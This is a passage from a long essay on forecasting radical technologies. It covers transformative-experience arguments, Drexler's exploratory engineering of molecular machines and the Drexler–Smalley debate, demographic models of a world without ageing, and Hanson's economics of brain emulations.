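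Once some people have tried a change, others can learn from their testimony. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside enjoys the experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that people who look for this reason are not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that they should make important personal choices using their own values. The first point is correct but doesn't show that they are choosing badly. Most people would be satisfied with good evidence that they would enjoy something.

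But such evidence can mislead. Sarah Moss gives a made-up example in which half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't just give herself a 50 per cent chance of finding it so. The first people to have their ageing stopped would probably be those keenest on a long life, so their delight would be weak evidence about everyone else. Reports from uploaded minds could also mislead, because a program that faithfully copied someone's behaviour would say that it felt fine, and might say so even if it felt nothing.

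### Which self decides?

Richard Pettigrew offers a way to deal with changing preferences. He suggests treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. Each self i gives an option a the value Vᵢ(a) and has a weight wᵢ, and the person chooses the option with the highest total:

V(a) = w₁V₁(a) + w₂V₂(a) + w₃V₃(a) + …

If people don't know what they will want later, they can estimate how likely each change is from the proportion of other people whose preferences changed that way. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that there may be no common scale for comparing their values. The weight given to each self also matters a great deal in a very long life. If each year of a thousand-year life counted equally, the first 40 years would carry 4 per cent of the weight, so a 40-year-old would be deciding almost entirely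 for future selves they don't yet know.

Another reply relies on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Derek Parfit's young Russian socialist, who will one day inherit a fortune, wants so strongly to keep his ideals that he tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses them. He can decide against the fortune without knowing what it is like to be rich. Paul's own solution is similar, since she suggests that people choose according to whether they want to discover what they would become. That makes the choice rational for a curious person, but it doesn't help someone who mainly wants to know whether the new life will be good. A big enough change might also alter the higher-order preferences.

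Chislenko saw this problem in 1998, when he remarked that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement. He called this "death forward", and proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. Parfit's Russian would presumably have refused. The philosopher Nicholas Agar takes a view closer to the Russian's in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), arguing that people have reason to reject radical enhancement because it would change what they value, even if their enhanced selves would be glad of it. The difficulty is that growing up also changes what people value, and few adults regret growing up.

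### What is left to argue about

Paul's argument is about the person making a choice, and it does not rule out forecasts of the results by other people. Statisticians forecast births well enough to plan schools, even though, on her view, each couple having a first child is about to learn something they could not have known beforehand. So someone can accept everything Paul says about uploading and still build an economic model of uploaded workers. Similarly, Bostrom's claim that posthumans are predictable need not conflict with Vinge's claim that nobody can imagine being one.

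But the two kinds of ignorance are connected. To forecast how many children 300-year-olds would have, we need to know what they would want, and nobody has lived that long. A forecaster can watch how people's choices change as lives gradually lengthen, or run the forecast with several assumed birth rates. The first method fails if the change is sudden, and the second fails if none of the assumptions matches what people come to want. Bostrom thought forecasters could learn the values of a superintelligence from the people who built it. Vinge expected the new minds to be so different that this kind of reasoning would fail. Defining terms more carefully would not settle this disagreement about forecasting.

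Definitions also don't settle whether a patient human could follow any explanation, because both sides mean the same thing by explaining. They don't settle how well anyone could steer events, either. Vinge himself wrote that if superhuman intelligence arrived gradually, it would be a matter of life and death for people to speculate about what it might be like. Speculation can save lives only if it sometimes shows which action would turn out better. We can be fairly confident that the 18-year terms for judges would create vacancies, because the rule itself requires them. But ageless judges would have centuries to get the rule repealed, and whether they would try depends on what they came to want.

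Two people could also agree on every forecast about the ageless society and still disagree about whether to create it. One might think centuries of health were well worth losing the old ideas of youth and age, while the other might think those ideas gave life its structure. People who lived in the society could describe what it was like, but they would judge it by preferences it had helped to form.

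## Designing molecular machines before they can be built

People can disagree about whether to create a new technology and still agree about whether it would work. K. Eric Drexler tried to determine whether molecular nanotechnology would work using only established physics, and his is probably the most detailed model of a technology that doesn't exist yet. He introduced the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), then set out the calculations in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he turned into a textbook, *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanosystems* starts by calculating how much individual parts shake and how much energy they waste. It then presents designs for bearings, gears, pumps, motors and mechanical computers, and combines such parts into a factory that could make many things, including more factories.

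### How exploratory engineering works

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer asks only whether a machine would work if people had the tools to make it, while an ordinary engineer has to design something that a factory can make soon, at a price somebody will pay. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler compares exploratory engineering to the first stage of ordinary design, when engineers choose a general concept.

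Since nobody can test the machine, he tries to keep doubtful assumptions out of the design. According to two of his rules quoted on the website Nanotechnology Now, he rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or that needs materials stronger than those people already know or can describe with accepted physical models. He also leaves wide safety margins. Because he isn't looking for the best design, he can make a rod much stiffer than necessary and accept a bulkier machine.

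Drexler wants a lower bound, a level of performance that at least one machine could reach. Lloyd's limits on computing are upper bounds, which no machine could exceed. New ideas are much less likely to invalidate a lower bound than a forecast. If someone invented a better machine, Drexler's design would be obsolete, but it would still work. Popper's point that nobody can foresee future ideas is therefore only a minor problem for the method.

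The method also gives no dates. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Drexler as saying that the method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the time-bound consequences of human actions. Drexler used the same approach in *Radical Abundance* (2013), a later book for general readers. Nick Szabo goes further in *Theoretical Applied Science*, complaining that hopes of building such machines soon distract people from the real value of Drexler's work.

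The method's weakness is that a complicated design depends on many assumptions at once. Drexler partly deals with this by offering alternatives, such as several ways of building up diamond. Suppose an engineer could carry out one step in five ways, each with an even chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one way works is 31/32, or about 97 per cent. But if the machine needs ten such steps, the probability that they all work is (31/32)¹⁰, or about 73 per cent. The alternatives also don't help if all five have the same flaw.

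### A rocket on paper

Drexler's model for this kind of work is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published a study of space travel by rocket in 1903. Its central equation is

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. To reach a low orbit, a rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which in modern engines gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. So m₀/m₁ must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. A rocket that weighs 85 tonnes at launch can therefore put 10 tonnes into orbit, and that has to cover the tanks and engines as well as the cargo.

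With gunpowder, even at a generous exhaust speed of 1 kilometre a second, the ratio would be e^9.4, or about 12,000. The equation therefore showed that gunpowder would never work, and that liquid fuels would be enough if someone could build light tanks and reliable engines. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 54 years later. The equation could not predict what the launch would cost, or the military rivalry that would persuade governments to pay for it.

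### How far a molecular arm shakes

One obvious worry about molecular machines is that heat would shake them too much for them to put anything in the right place. At room temperature this shaking matters far more than quantum uncertainty, according to the encyclopedia AccessScience. Drexler's way of estimating it is to treat a molecular arm as a spring. If the arm has stiffness kₛ, pushing its tip sideways by a distance x stores an energy of ½kₛx². In classical physics, the average thermal energy of such a motion is ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Setting the two equal gives

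⟨x²⟩ = kT/kₛ

for the average of the squared displacement.

At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the typical displacement is the square root of 4.1 × 10⁻²², which is 0.020 nanometres. On one common surface of diamond, the outermost atoms are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tip aimed at one atom would have to stray more than 0.125 nanometres towards the next to be closer to it. To be cautious, suppose the tip makes a mistake if it strays 0.1 nanometres in that direction, which is 4.9 times the typical displacement. Thermal displacements follow a bell curve, so the tip would stray that far about once in two million attempts.

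An arm twice as stiff would shake only about 30 per cent less, but the error rate would fall to about one in 500 billion, because large displacements are very rare on a bell curve. This is why Drexler's safety margins can be effective. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Robert Freitas describes an arm of about four million atoms that could pick the correct end of a carbon-carbon double bond with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. In the diamond example, an arm would need a stiffness of about 26 newtons per metre to match that rate.

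Even then, a large product would contain mistakes. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would leave some 50 billion of them out of place. A factory would have to check its parts, discard bad ones and tolerate the faults it missed.

The calculation shows only where the tip will be. It assumes that somebody can build the arm, that the arm's atoms stay in place, and that the right chemical reaction happens when the tip arrives.

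### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, attacked the assumption about chemistry. He had taken up nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*, but in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he wrote that people would never see Drexler's tiny robots.

Smalley reasoned that the electrons holding atoms together respond to every atom nearby. To put one atom in place, a robot would therefore need to control all the atoms around it, with an arm for each. The reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, and the arms are also made of atoms, so there isn't room for them. He called this the fat fingers problem. The sticky fingers problem was that an atom would often stick to the arm carrying it and fail to come off in the right spot. Smalley maintained that both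 problems were fundamental and unavoidable.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which became the first of four letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, a feature in Chemical & Engineering News. He said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so do not have to be held individually. He pointed out that enzymes, which speed up reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins, have no such fingers either.

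That is a good answer to the claim of impossibility. Freitas and Ralph Merkle add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that even if some reactions don't work, a great many others might. If either problem were fundamental, ribosomes couldn't work. But ribosomes only string together amino acids, so they don't show that a machine could build diamond.

Smalley used the mention of enzymes to argue against Drexler. If Drexler's machines used something like enzymes, he wrote, they would need water, and nothing made in water could be much like steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If they didn't need water, Drexler would have to describe a new kind of chemistry. Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that many also work in almost dry organic solvents. But his question about how to build a solid such as silicon was fair.

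Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a vacuum, keep them away from anything they shouldn't react with, and press them together at the best angle. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details, and the rest of his reply was mostly about computers, conveyors and spare parts. Smalley complained that Drexler had stopped discussing real chemistry. He said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love.

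Drexler and Smalley were partly talking about different things. Drexler had cited enzymes as evidence that precise chemistry is possible without fingers, but Smalley thought he was proposing to use them as tools. When Smalley wanted a list of reactions, Drexler described the plan of a factory. A drawing printed with the letters did show a specific reaction. A tool brings up a fragment containing two carbon atoms, which bonds to the surface. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of its own bonds to the fragment, and pulls away to break the other. A chemist could have checked whether this answer to the sticky fingers problem was likely to work, but neither man discussed it in the letters.

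By his last letter, Smalley's best argument had also become weaker than his original claim. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing case that the list of reliable reactions could be anything but "a very, very short list". That might be true, and it would make the factory far less useful, but it still allows for some reliable reactions, and arguing about fingers could not settle how many.

### The review of 2006

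The US Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure without anyone placing them. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the council's review *A Matter of Size*, concluded that people could already make materials and simple devices this way. But errors accumulate as the number of parts rises, so complicated products would need a more controlled method. The review committee therefore decided to consider Drexler's proposals too.

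Its members were much less dismissive than Smalley. They accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, and that people could model structures they had no tools to build. They also reported, without endorsing, arguments that such systems could far exceed living cells in speed, accuracy and efficiency. They concluded that people could do the calculations, but that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that anyone would eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They said the same of the best route to such machines.

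Nobody could predict the error rate, even though it takes only a few lines to calculate, because kT/kₛ gives it only for an arm of known stiffness doing a reaction that works, and nobody had demonstrated either. As the committee put it, showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". Drexler could answer that he was claiming a lower bound, not predicting what people would eventually achieve. That answers part of the objection, but the lower bound is also in doubt because nobody had done experiments on key parts of the design.

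The committee compared his work to Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, but also to studies of space elevators, cables that would reach from the ground into space. Nobody has built one, because nobody can make a cable that is long and strong enough. Comparing his work with rockets alone could mislead, because people tend to remember the exploratory designs that succeeded.

The physicist Richard Jones came to a similar view of the book. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he writes that it contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it and that its proposals don't obviously break physical laws. But he sees serious difficulties with the proposals, and suggests that people might do better to use synthetic materials to copy how cells work. Cells make use of the thermal shaking that Drexler's stiff machines have to resist.

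Drexler's supporters were fairly pleased with the review. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, called the review quite good compared with earlier reports from Washington and welcomed its call for experiments.

### What people have built since

Experimenters have made progress on several parts of the problem. Some use scanning probes, microscopes with a tip so sharp that it can detect or move single atoms. In 2003 a team in Osaka used mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a crystal surface and put others back. So Freitas and Merkle had some reason to say in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that laboratories had already demonstrated chemistry by positioning. In 2008 the Osaka researchers wrote the letters "Si" in twelve silicon atoms at room temperature.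 This took about an hour and a half, and at that rate placing a gram of silicon would take 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

Other teams have made and broken chosen bonds. In 2012 physicists in Australia made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom in silicon. They positioned the atom by using a probe to remove selected hydrogen atoms from the silicon's surface. In 2019 chemists from Oxford and IBM made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by using a probe to knock unwanted groups off a larger molecule. In 2022 an IBM-led team changed the voltage on a probe's tip to choose which of several structures a single molecule would form.

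These experiments needed neither enzymes nor water, so they count against the strongest version of Smalley's objection. But researchers have still demonstrated only a few such reactions, most of which rely on electric current rather than mechanical positioning, and many work only near absolute zero. Nobody has used a probe to build a three-dimensional diamond part like those Drexler designed.

DNA nanotechnology has advanced faster. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape by adding about 200 short strands that pin it together, a method called DNA origami. The strands assemble themselves, so a test tube can produce billions of copies at once. In 2018 researchers in Munich built a DNA arm that they could point in different directions within milliseconds using an electric field. But DNA is much softer than diamond, and a DNA arm shakes far too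 much to be aimed at one atom rather than its neighbour.

In a 1981 paper, Drexler originally proposed starting with protein design. David Baker's group designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, and Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. His group has since designed protein axles that fit into protein rings, though only random thermal motion turns them. In 2025 it reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a reaction with several steps. Researchers now use artificial intelligence for much of the design work. They are getting better at making enzymes, which Smalley said a molecular tool would have to closely resemble.

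As of 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that can build a wide range of solid products atom by atom, let alone a factory of such machines. Freitas and Merkle themselves say in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* that showing the idea is feasible will require overcoming a great many technical challenges. Open Philanthropy, a funder that has studied the risks, found little agreement about whether the technology is feasible, or how or when anyone might develop it.

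### Routes, dates and prices

The route Drexler suggested in 2003 has held up better than one might expect. He proposed making simple molecular machines in liquid by self-assembly, using them to gain some control over reactions, and then building stiffer machines with them. Work on DNA and proteins fits the first stage, but most of the researchers want medicines, sensors or better enzymes and may never have a reason to attempt the later stages.

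Predictions of dates have fared worse. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease. The decade isn't over, but nobody has built the basic machine. The 2006 committee was more careful. It calculated that chipmakers would reach atomic dimensions in about forty years if they kept halving the size of their smallest features every five years, but warned that unpredictable factors could change this. On that trend, the narrowest wires in mass-produced chips should now be about 6 nanometres wide, but they are still around 10.

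Physics seems more useful for estimating productivity. If a machine's parts become a million times smaller but move at the same speed, each movement covers a millionth of the distance, so they can repeat it a million times as often. Freitas's arm and its supports would weigh about as much as eight million carbon atoms. Drexler thought such arms could make a million steps a second, so if each step added one carbon atom, an arm could handle its own weight in material in about eight seconds.

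A molecular factory's products could be expensive even if they were made from common elements. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, yet a leading chip factory costs more than 10 billion dollars. The price of the products would depend on who could design them, how often the machinery failed, and who owned the patents. A second factory might be cheap if the first could build it, but the first factory's owners might have good reasons not to allow that.

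Both men also drew social conclusions that their physics couldn't support. Drexler wrote that a country failing to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming unilaterally, but that depends on what its rivals would do. Smalley told Drexler that he and his followers had "scared our children" with stories of self-copying robots spreading across the world. By then Drexler was proposing desktop factories with no free-roaming robots. But bacteria already copy themselves in the wild, so physics doesn't forbid every machine that could, and desktop factories would be safer only if people chose to build only that kind.

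## Modelling a world without ageing and a world of copied minds

Drexler could use physics to estimate how fast a molecular factory would work, but not to predict who would own it. Demographers and economists have built conditional models to answer such social questions about two other technologies. Some models describe a world in which people no longer age. Another, mostly by Robin Hanson, describes a world in which firms run copies of human minds on computers.

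### Lives without a usual end

Ageless people would still die of accidents, violence and infections. Suppose everyone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, whatever their age, which is roughly the risk for people in their twenties in the safest rich countries. If the yearly risk is p, the average remaining life is 1/p, or 2,000 years. The median is shorter. Half of a group is still alive after t years when

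(1 − p)^t = 1/2

which gives t ≈ 0.693/p, or about 1,390 years. The average is higher because a few people live far longer than the rest, and about one in ten would live more than 4,600 years. Someone who had already lived for 3,000 years could expect another 2,000, just like a 20-year-old.

The 1 in 2,000 figure is much less certain than the arithmetic. Nobody has measured death rates over thousands of years of modern life, and one very bad war could kill more people than centuries of accidents. People with so much to lose might also make roads and houses much safer.

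### Why the population need not explode

It seems obvious that if nobody died, the population would grow without limit. But suppose each generation has 0.75 times as many children as it has members, which is about 1.5 children per woman. A founding generation of N people has 0.75N children, who have 0.5625N children, and so on. Even if nobody ever dies, the total is

N(1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = N/(1 − 0.75) = 4N

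so the population never exceeds four times the founding generation. The limit depends heavily on the ratio. At 0.9 it would be 10N, at 0.99 it would be 100N, and at 1 there would be no limit at all.

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky got a different result because he made a different assumption about births. In *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, More quotes him telling the US President's Council on Bioethics in 2002 that if Americans stopped dying, the population would grow at its birth rate of about 15 per thousand a year, more slowly than during the baby boom after the Second World War. He put the doubling time at 53 years, although 15 per thousand gives about 46. Either way, a population growing at a steady rate never levels off. Olshansky fixed the number of births per thousand people, whereas the series above fixes the number of children each person has in a lifetime.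 If women still stopped having children in their forties, a growing share of an ageless population would be past that age, and births per thousand would fall.

A treatment that stopped ageing might also keep women fertile. Even if couples had only 1.5 children every hundred years, there would be 7.5 births per thousand people each year. With 0.5 deaths per thousand, the population would double about once a century.

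### Sweden without ageing

*Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) starts with the population of a real country instead of a founding generation. It takes the 9.1 million people living in Sweden in 2005 and projects the population a hundred years ahead. The method divides people by age and sex, applies a death rate to each group, moves the survivors up to the next age, and adds the babies born to women of childbearing age. Gavrilov and Gavrilova kept birth rates at their 2005 level and changed only the death rates. More, an advocate of life extension, summarises the results.

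| Scenario | Change in population by 2105 |
|---|---|
| No treatment for ageing | falls by a third |
| 10 per cent of people stop ageing at 60 | falls by 28 per cent |
| 10 per cent at first, then 1 per cent more each year until only 5 per cent refuse | falls by 13.5 per cent |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | rises by 22 per cent |
| From 40, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a 10-year-old | rises by 47 per cent |

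People who stopped ageing at 60 would keep the annual death risk of a 60-year-old, which is more than 1 in 200. Their median lifespan would be 134 years for men and 180 for women. That is much longer than people live now, but far short of a thousand years.

In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, Gavrilov and Gavrilova say they chose Sweden for its detailed and accurate records. They say that population growth has an upper limit whenever women have fewer than two children on average, and that any answer for the whole world would be a set of scenarios based on different assumptions about fertility.

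Sweden's population since 2005 shows how much those assumptions matter. By the end of 2024 it had reached about 10.6 million, roughly 17 per cent more than in 2005, even though people still aged. Much of the increase came from immigration. The projection evidently left immigration out, because Sweden's 2005 birth rate alone would shrink the population by about a third over three generations. Fertility has also fallen, from about 1.77 children per woman in 2005 to 1.43 in 2024. If nobody died, a founding generation would grow about sevenfold at the 2005 rate, but only a little more than threefold at the 2024 rate. The projection was conditional, so these changes do not refute it, but Swedish housing plans based on it would have provided too few homes.

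Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* describes a global model that projects 14.8 billion people in 2100 without ageing, compared with 10.1 billion in its base case. The increase is larger than Sweden's 22 per cent partly because many countries had much higher birth rates. The modellers warned that longer fertile lives might raise birth rates and that public concern about crowding might lower them. They also expected poor and middle-income countries to struggle to pay for treatment, even if prices were cut by up to 95 per cent in the poorest.

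### What a head count leaves out

These models count people, so they can't show how those people would divide jobs and power. Suppose a university has 300 professors who each stay for 30 years, so it appoints about ten new ones a year. If professors never aged and left only when they died, and 1 in 2,000 died each year, the university would appoint about one every seven years. Professors might get bored and leave sooner, but a demographer couldn't predict that from population figures.

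Old age has also ended the rule of dictators whom nobody could overthrow. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, aged 82, and the country held free elections 19 months later. If Franco hadn't aged, he might still be in power, or somebody might have overthrown him once it was clear that waiting for him to die wouldn't help. Spain's population would be almost the same in either case.

The figure of 2,000 years also assumes that people want to keep living. If one person in 500 chose to die each year, the average remaining life would fall to 400 years, because this choice would cause four times as many deaths as accidents and infections combined. Nobody knows how many people would choose to die. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that humans cannot confidently judge whether such a life would be better or worse than their own,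 and that their dedication to bringing it about is therefore irrational. The charge of irrationality seems too strong if people could stop the treatment whenever they liked. But the uncertainty is a good reason for demographers to model several rates of chosen death, as they do with birth rates.

### Will anyone stop ageing this century?

A person can accept all these calculations and still doubt that the treatment will ever exist. In October 2024, Olshansky and three colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* in *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade. In most of these places, they found, gains had slowed to well below that rate.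 They thought it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women or 5 per cent of men would reach 100, and concluded that radical extension was implausible this century unless somebody markedly slowed ageing itself.

The slowdown occurs because an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk at every age would add only roughly eight years of life, because it would make adults as safe as people eight years younger. Curing a single disease adds less, because people soon die of something else. More cites an estimate that curing cancer would add about 3.5 years to life expectancy.

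Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies that seventy years is a long time in medicine, as comparing today's treatments with those of the 1950s shows, and that the industry trying to treat ageing is barely a decade old. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets, the drug rapamycin and genetic changes have all lengthened animals' maximum lifespans, and that doctors have not yet applied such treatments to people. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argues that even a modest success could lead to extreme life extension. If the first treatment gave 60-year-olds another 20 years, for example, researchers would have those years to develop a better one.

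These replies don't really contradict Olshansky's conclusion, which allows for a treatment that slows ageing. The dispute is over how likely researchers are to find one, and death rates from before such a treatment existed can't settle that. Success in mice is only weak evidence about humans, who already live some thirty times as long. Fedichev, in *Playing the Long Game Towards Radical Life Extension*, advocates the goal but thinks it needs entirely new approaches. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* casts doubt on all the prominent proposals, including reprogramming old cells to make them younger, because the body is so closely integrated that it would be hard to inhibit ageing without harmful side effects.

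New longevity records wouldn't prove the optimists right either. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* gives a 13 per cent chance that someone will reach 130 this century. After 110, people have roughly an even chance of dying each year, so each extra year on the record requires about twice as many people to reach 110. The record can therefore rise by a few years just because more people reach that age.

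### What copying a brain would take

Researchers have worked out in some detail what it would take to copy a human brain, though no one is likely to do it soon. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divided the work into scanning a brain finely enough to see its connections, turning the images into a model of its cells, and running that model with a body and surroundings, real or simulated. They thought a scan would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. They estimated that the computer would need to do between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations a second, depending on how much detail mattered.

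That range is wide because of a gap in biological knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that at some scale, perhaps that of the electrical behaviour of neurons, the brain follows rules that can ignore the finer detail. Physical law doesn't guarantee that such a scale exists. The copy would only have to behave as the original person plausibly might, not predict exactly what that person did next, which chaos would probably prevent.

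In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review progress since the 2008 roadmap. They distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only matches the brain's outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out. An emulation of her would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

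Mapping has advanced furthest. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections. Better software might be able to do that checking, which accounts for most of the cost.

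A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or which chemicals change a cell's behaviour. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but their models still reproduce only some of its behaviour. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Computers are a smaller obstacle, since researchers have already run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". That is a guess about future discoveries, and as of 2026 nobody has published a map of every connection in even a mouse's brain.

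### When workers can be copied

Hanson assumes that all this succeeds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he calls an uploaded mind an em, short for emulation, and describes the ems' work, cities and love affairs over some 400 pages. He supposes that ems can do their originals' jobs and are cheap to run. He also supposes that they arrive before anyone can build other machines to do the same work more cheaply, and before anyone understands brains well enough to redesign them. An emulation could run without that understanding, just as a computer can run an old program that no living programmer understands.

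His conclusion about wages follows in a few steps. Suppose accountants earn $40 an hour, and running a copy of a good one costs $2 an hour, including the computer, electricity and cooling. Anyone who runs another copy gains $38 an hour, so people run more of them. As accountants multiply, firms use them for less valuable work, and the wage falls. Adding copies is profitable as long as the wage is above the running cost, so competition drives the wage down towards that cost.

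This is Malthus's argument with copying in place of births. Wages in rich countries have stayed far above subsistence partly because it takes about twenty years to raise a worker, and parents don't have children because employers are short of staff. An em, by contrast, can be copied in minutes. Ordinary people could not live on $2 an hour, so Hanson expects them to live on rents and investments, which would grow with the economy. Those who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

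Cheap copying would also speed up growth. If a country today doubled its machines but not its workers, many of the machines would stand idle. An em economy could manufacture workers as well as machines, so it could keep doubling its output until it ran short of land, energy or materials. Standard economics supports this conclusion but does not determine how long each doubling would take.

Hanson based his main estimate on history. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 250 and then by about 67. If another change of similar size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence, and von Foerster's population curve failed even though it fitted 24 points. Hanson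 also considered how quickly factories can produce their own weight in machinery. This is better evidence because it points to a mechanism, but it leaves out delays such as lawsuits over factory sites.

Such an economy would seem less frantic to the ems than to us. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. If the economy doubled every month, that em would experience each doubling as taking 83 years.

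### What the model takes from physics

Signal delay and heat, which limit the size of any fast mind, also shape the ems' cities. A typical em would wait more than a minute, by its own sense of time, for a signal to travel halfway round the Earth. Hanson therefore predicts a few dense cities with elaborate cooling systems. These are some of his safest predictions, because they would hold for almost any fast minds that worked together.

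The argument about wages depends on politics as well as economics. A government could keep wages high by limiting copying, much as some cities limit taxis. Hanson thinks this would take strong worldwide coordination, because places without limits would soon outgrow the rest. If two regions started with equal output, and one doubled its output every month and the other every two months, the first would produce 64 times as much as the second after a year. That calculation uses the fast growth estimate. If growth were slower, limits on copying would be easier to keep.

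Other conclusions depend on human nature. Hanson expects employers to copy mostly a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Many ems would work for a few hours and then end, or retire to run very slowly. This requires that some people agree to be copied and that their copies keep working hard for low pay. Hanson thinks this is likely, because most humans in history worked for little more than subsistence, and because today's most productive workers offer clues about what ems would be like. If only one person in ten million agreed, there would be about 800 originals. But people that unusual may differ from the rest of us in many other ways, so surveys of ordinary workers would be a poor guide to a society made up of copies of these people.

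### Whether ems would stay human

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reviewed the book in 2016 and thought Hanson's future wasn't strange enough. He expected people who could run brains on computers to alter them, perhaps until the brains were no longer recognisably human. Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, objected that owners would choose extremely docile minds to copy, so ems would serve humans much as slaves do. Hanson replied that the most productive workers today are not especially docile. That is decent evidence about jobs in free economies, but an employer who could copy anybody and delete copies that complained might look for different qualities.

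Hanson replies that brains would be hard to edit because they are enormously complex and nobody designed them to be easy to change. He expects only modest adjustments during the period he describes, which might last a year or two before something else replaced it. But the ems' speed weakens his argument. Researchers running a thousand times faster than we do would experience two years as 2,000, and they could test each change on thousands of identical copies. Laboratories today can do nothing like that with human brains, so the slow progress of neuroscience is weak evidence that ems would stay as they were.

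Editing ems' minds would affect some of Hanson's conclusions more than others. If someone removed an em's interest in love, the chapters about love would fail, but firms would still make more copies whenever a copy earned more than it cost. Hanson made a similar point against Vinge in 1998, that much of economics depends little on the details of the minds it describes. But the argument about wages assumes that workers compete with one another. If copies of one person bargained as a group and refused to undercut one another, wages could stay higher. This is more than a remote possibility, because Hanson expects copies of the same person to form close clans.

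Hanson's scenario also depends on ems arriving before other machines can do most human work cheaply. Otherwise few firms would pay for ems, and his economy would never appear. That seems a more serious risk now than it did in 2016. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply trusted human thinking while others develop superintelligence. That hope also depends on emulations arriving in time.

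### Ten steps at 90 per cent

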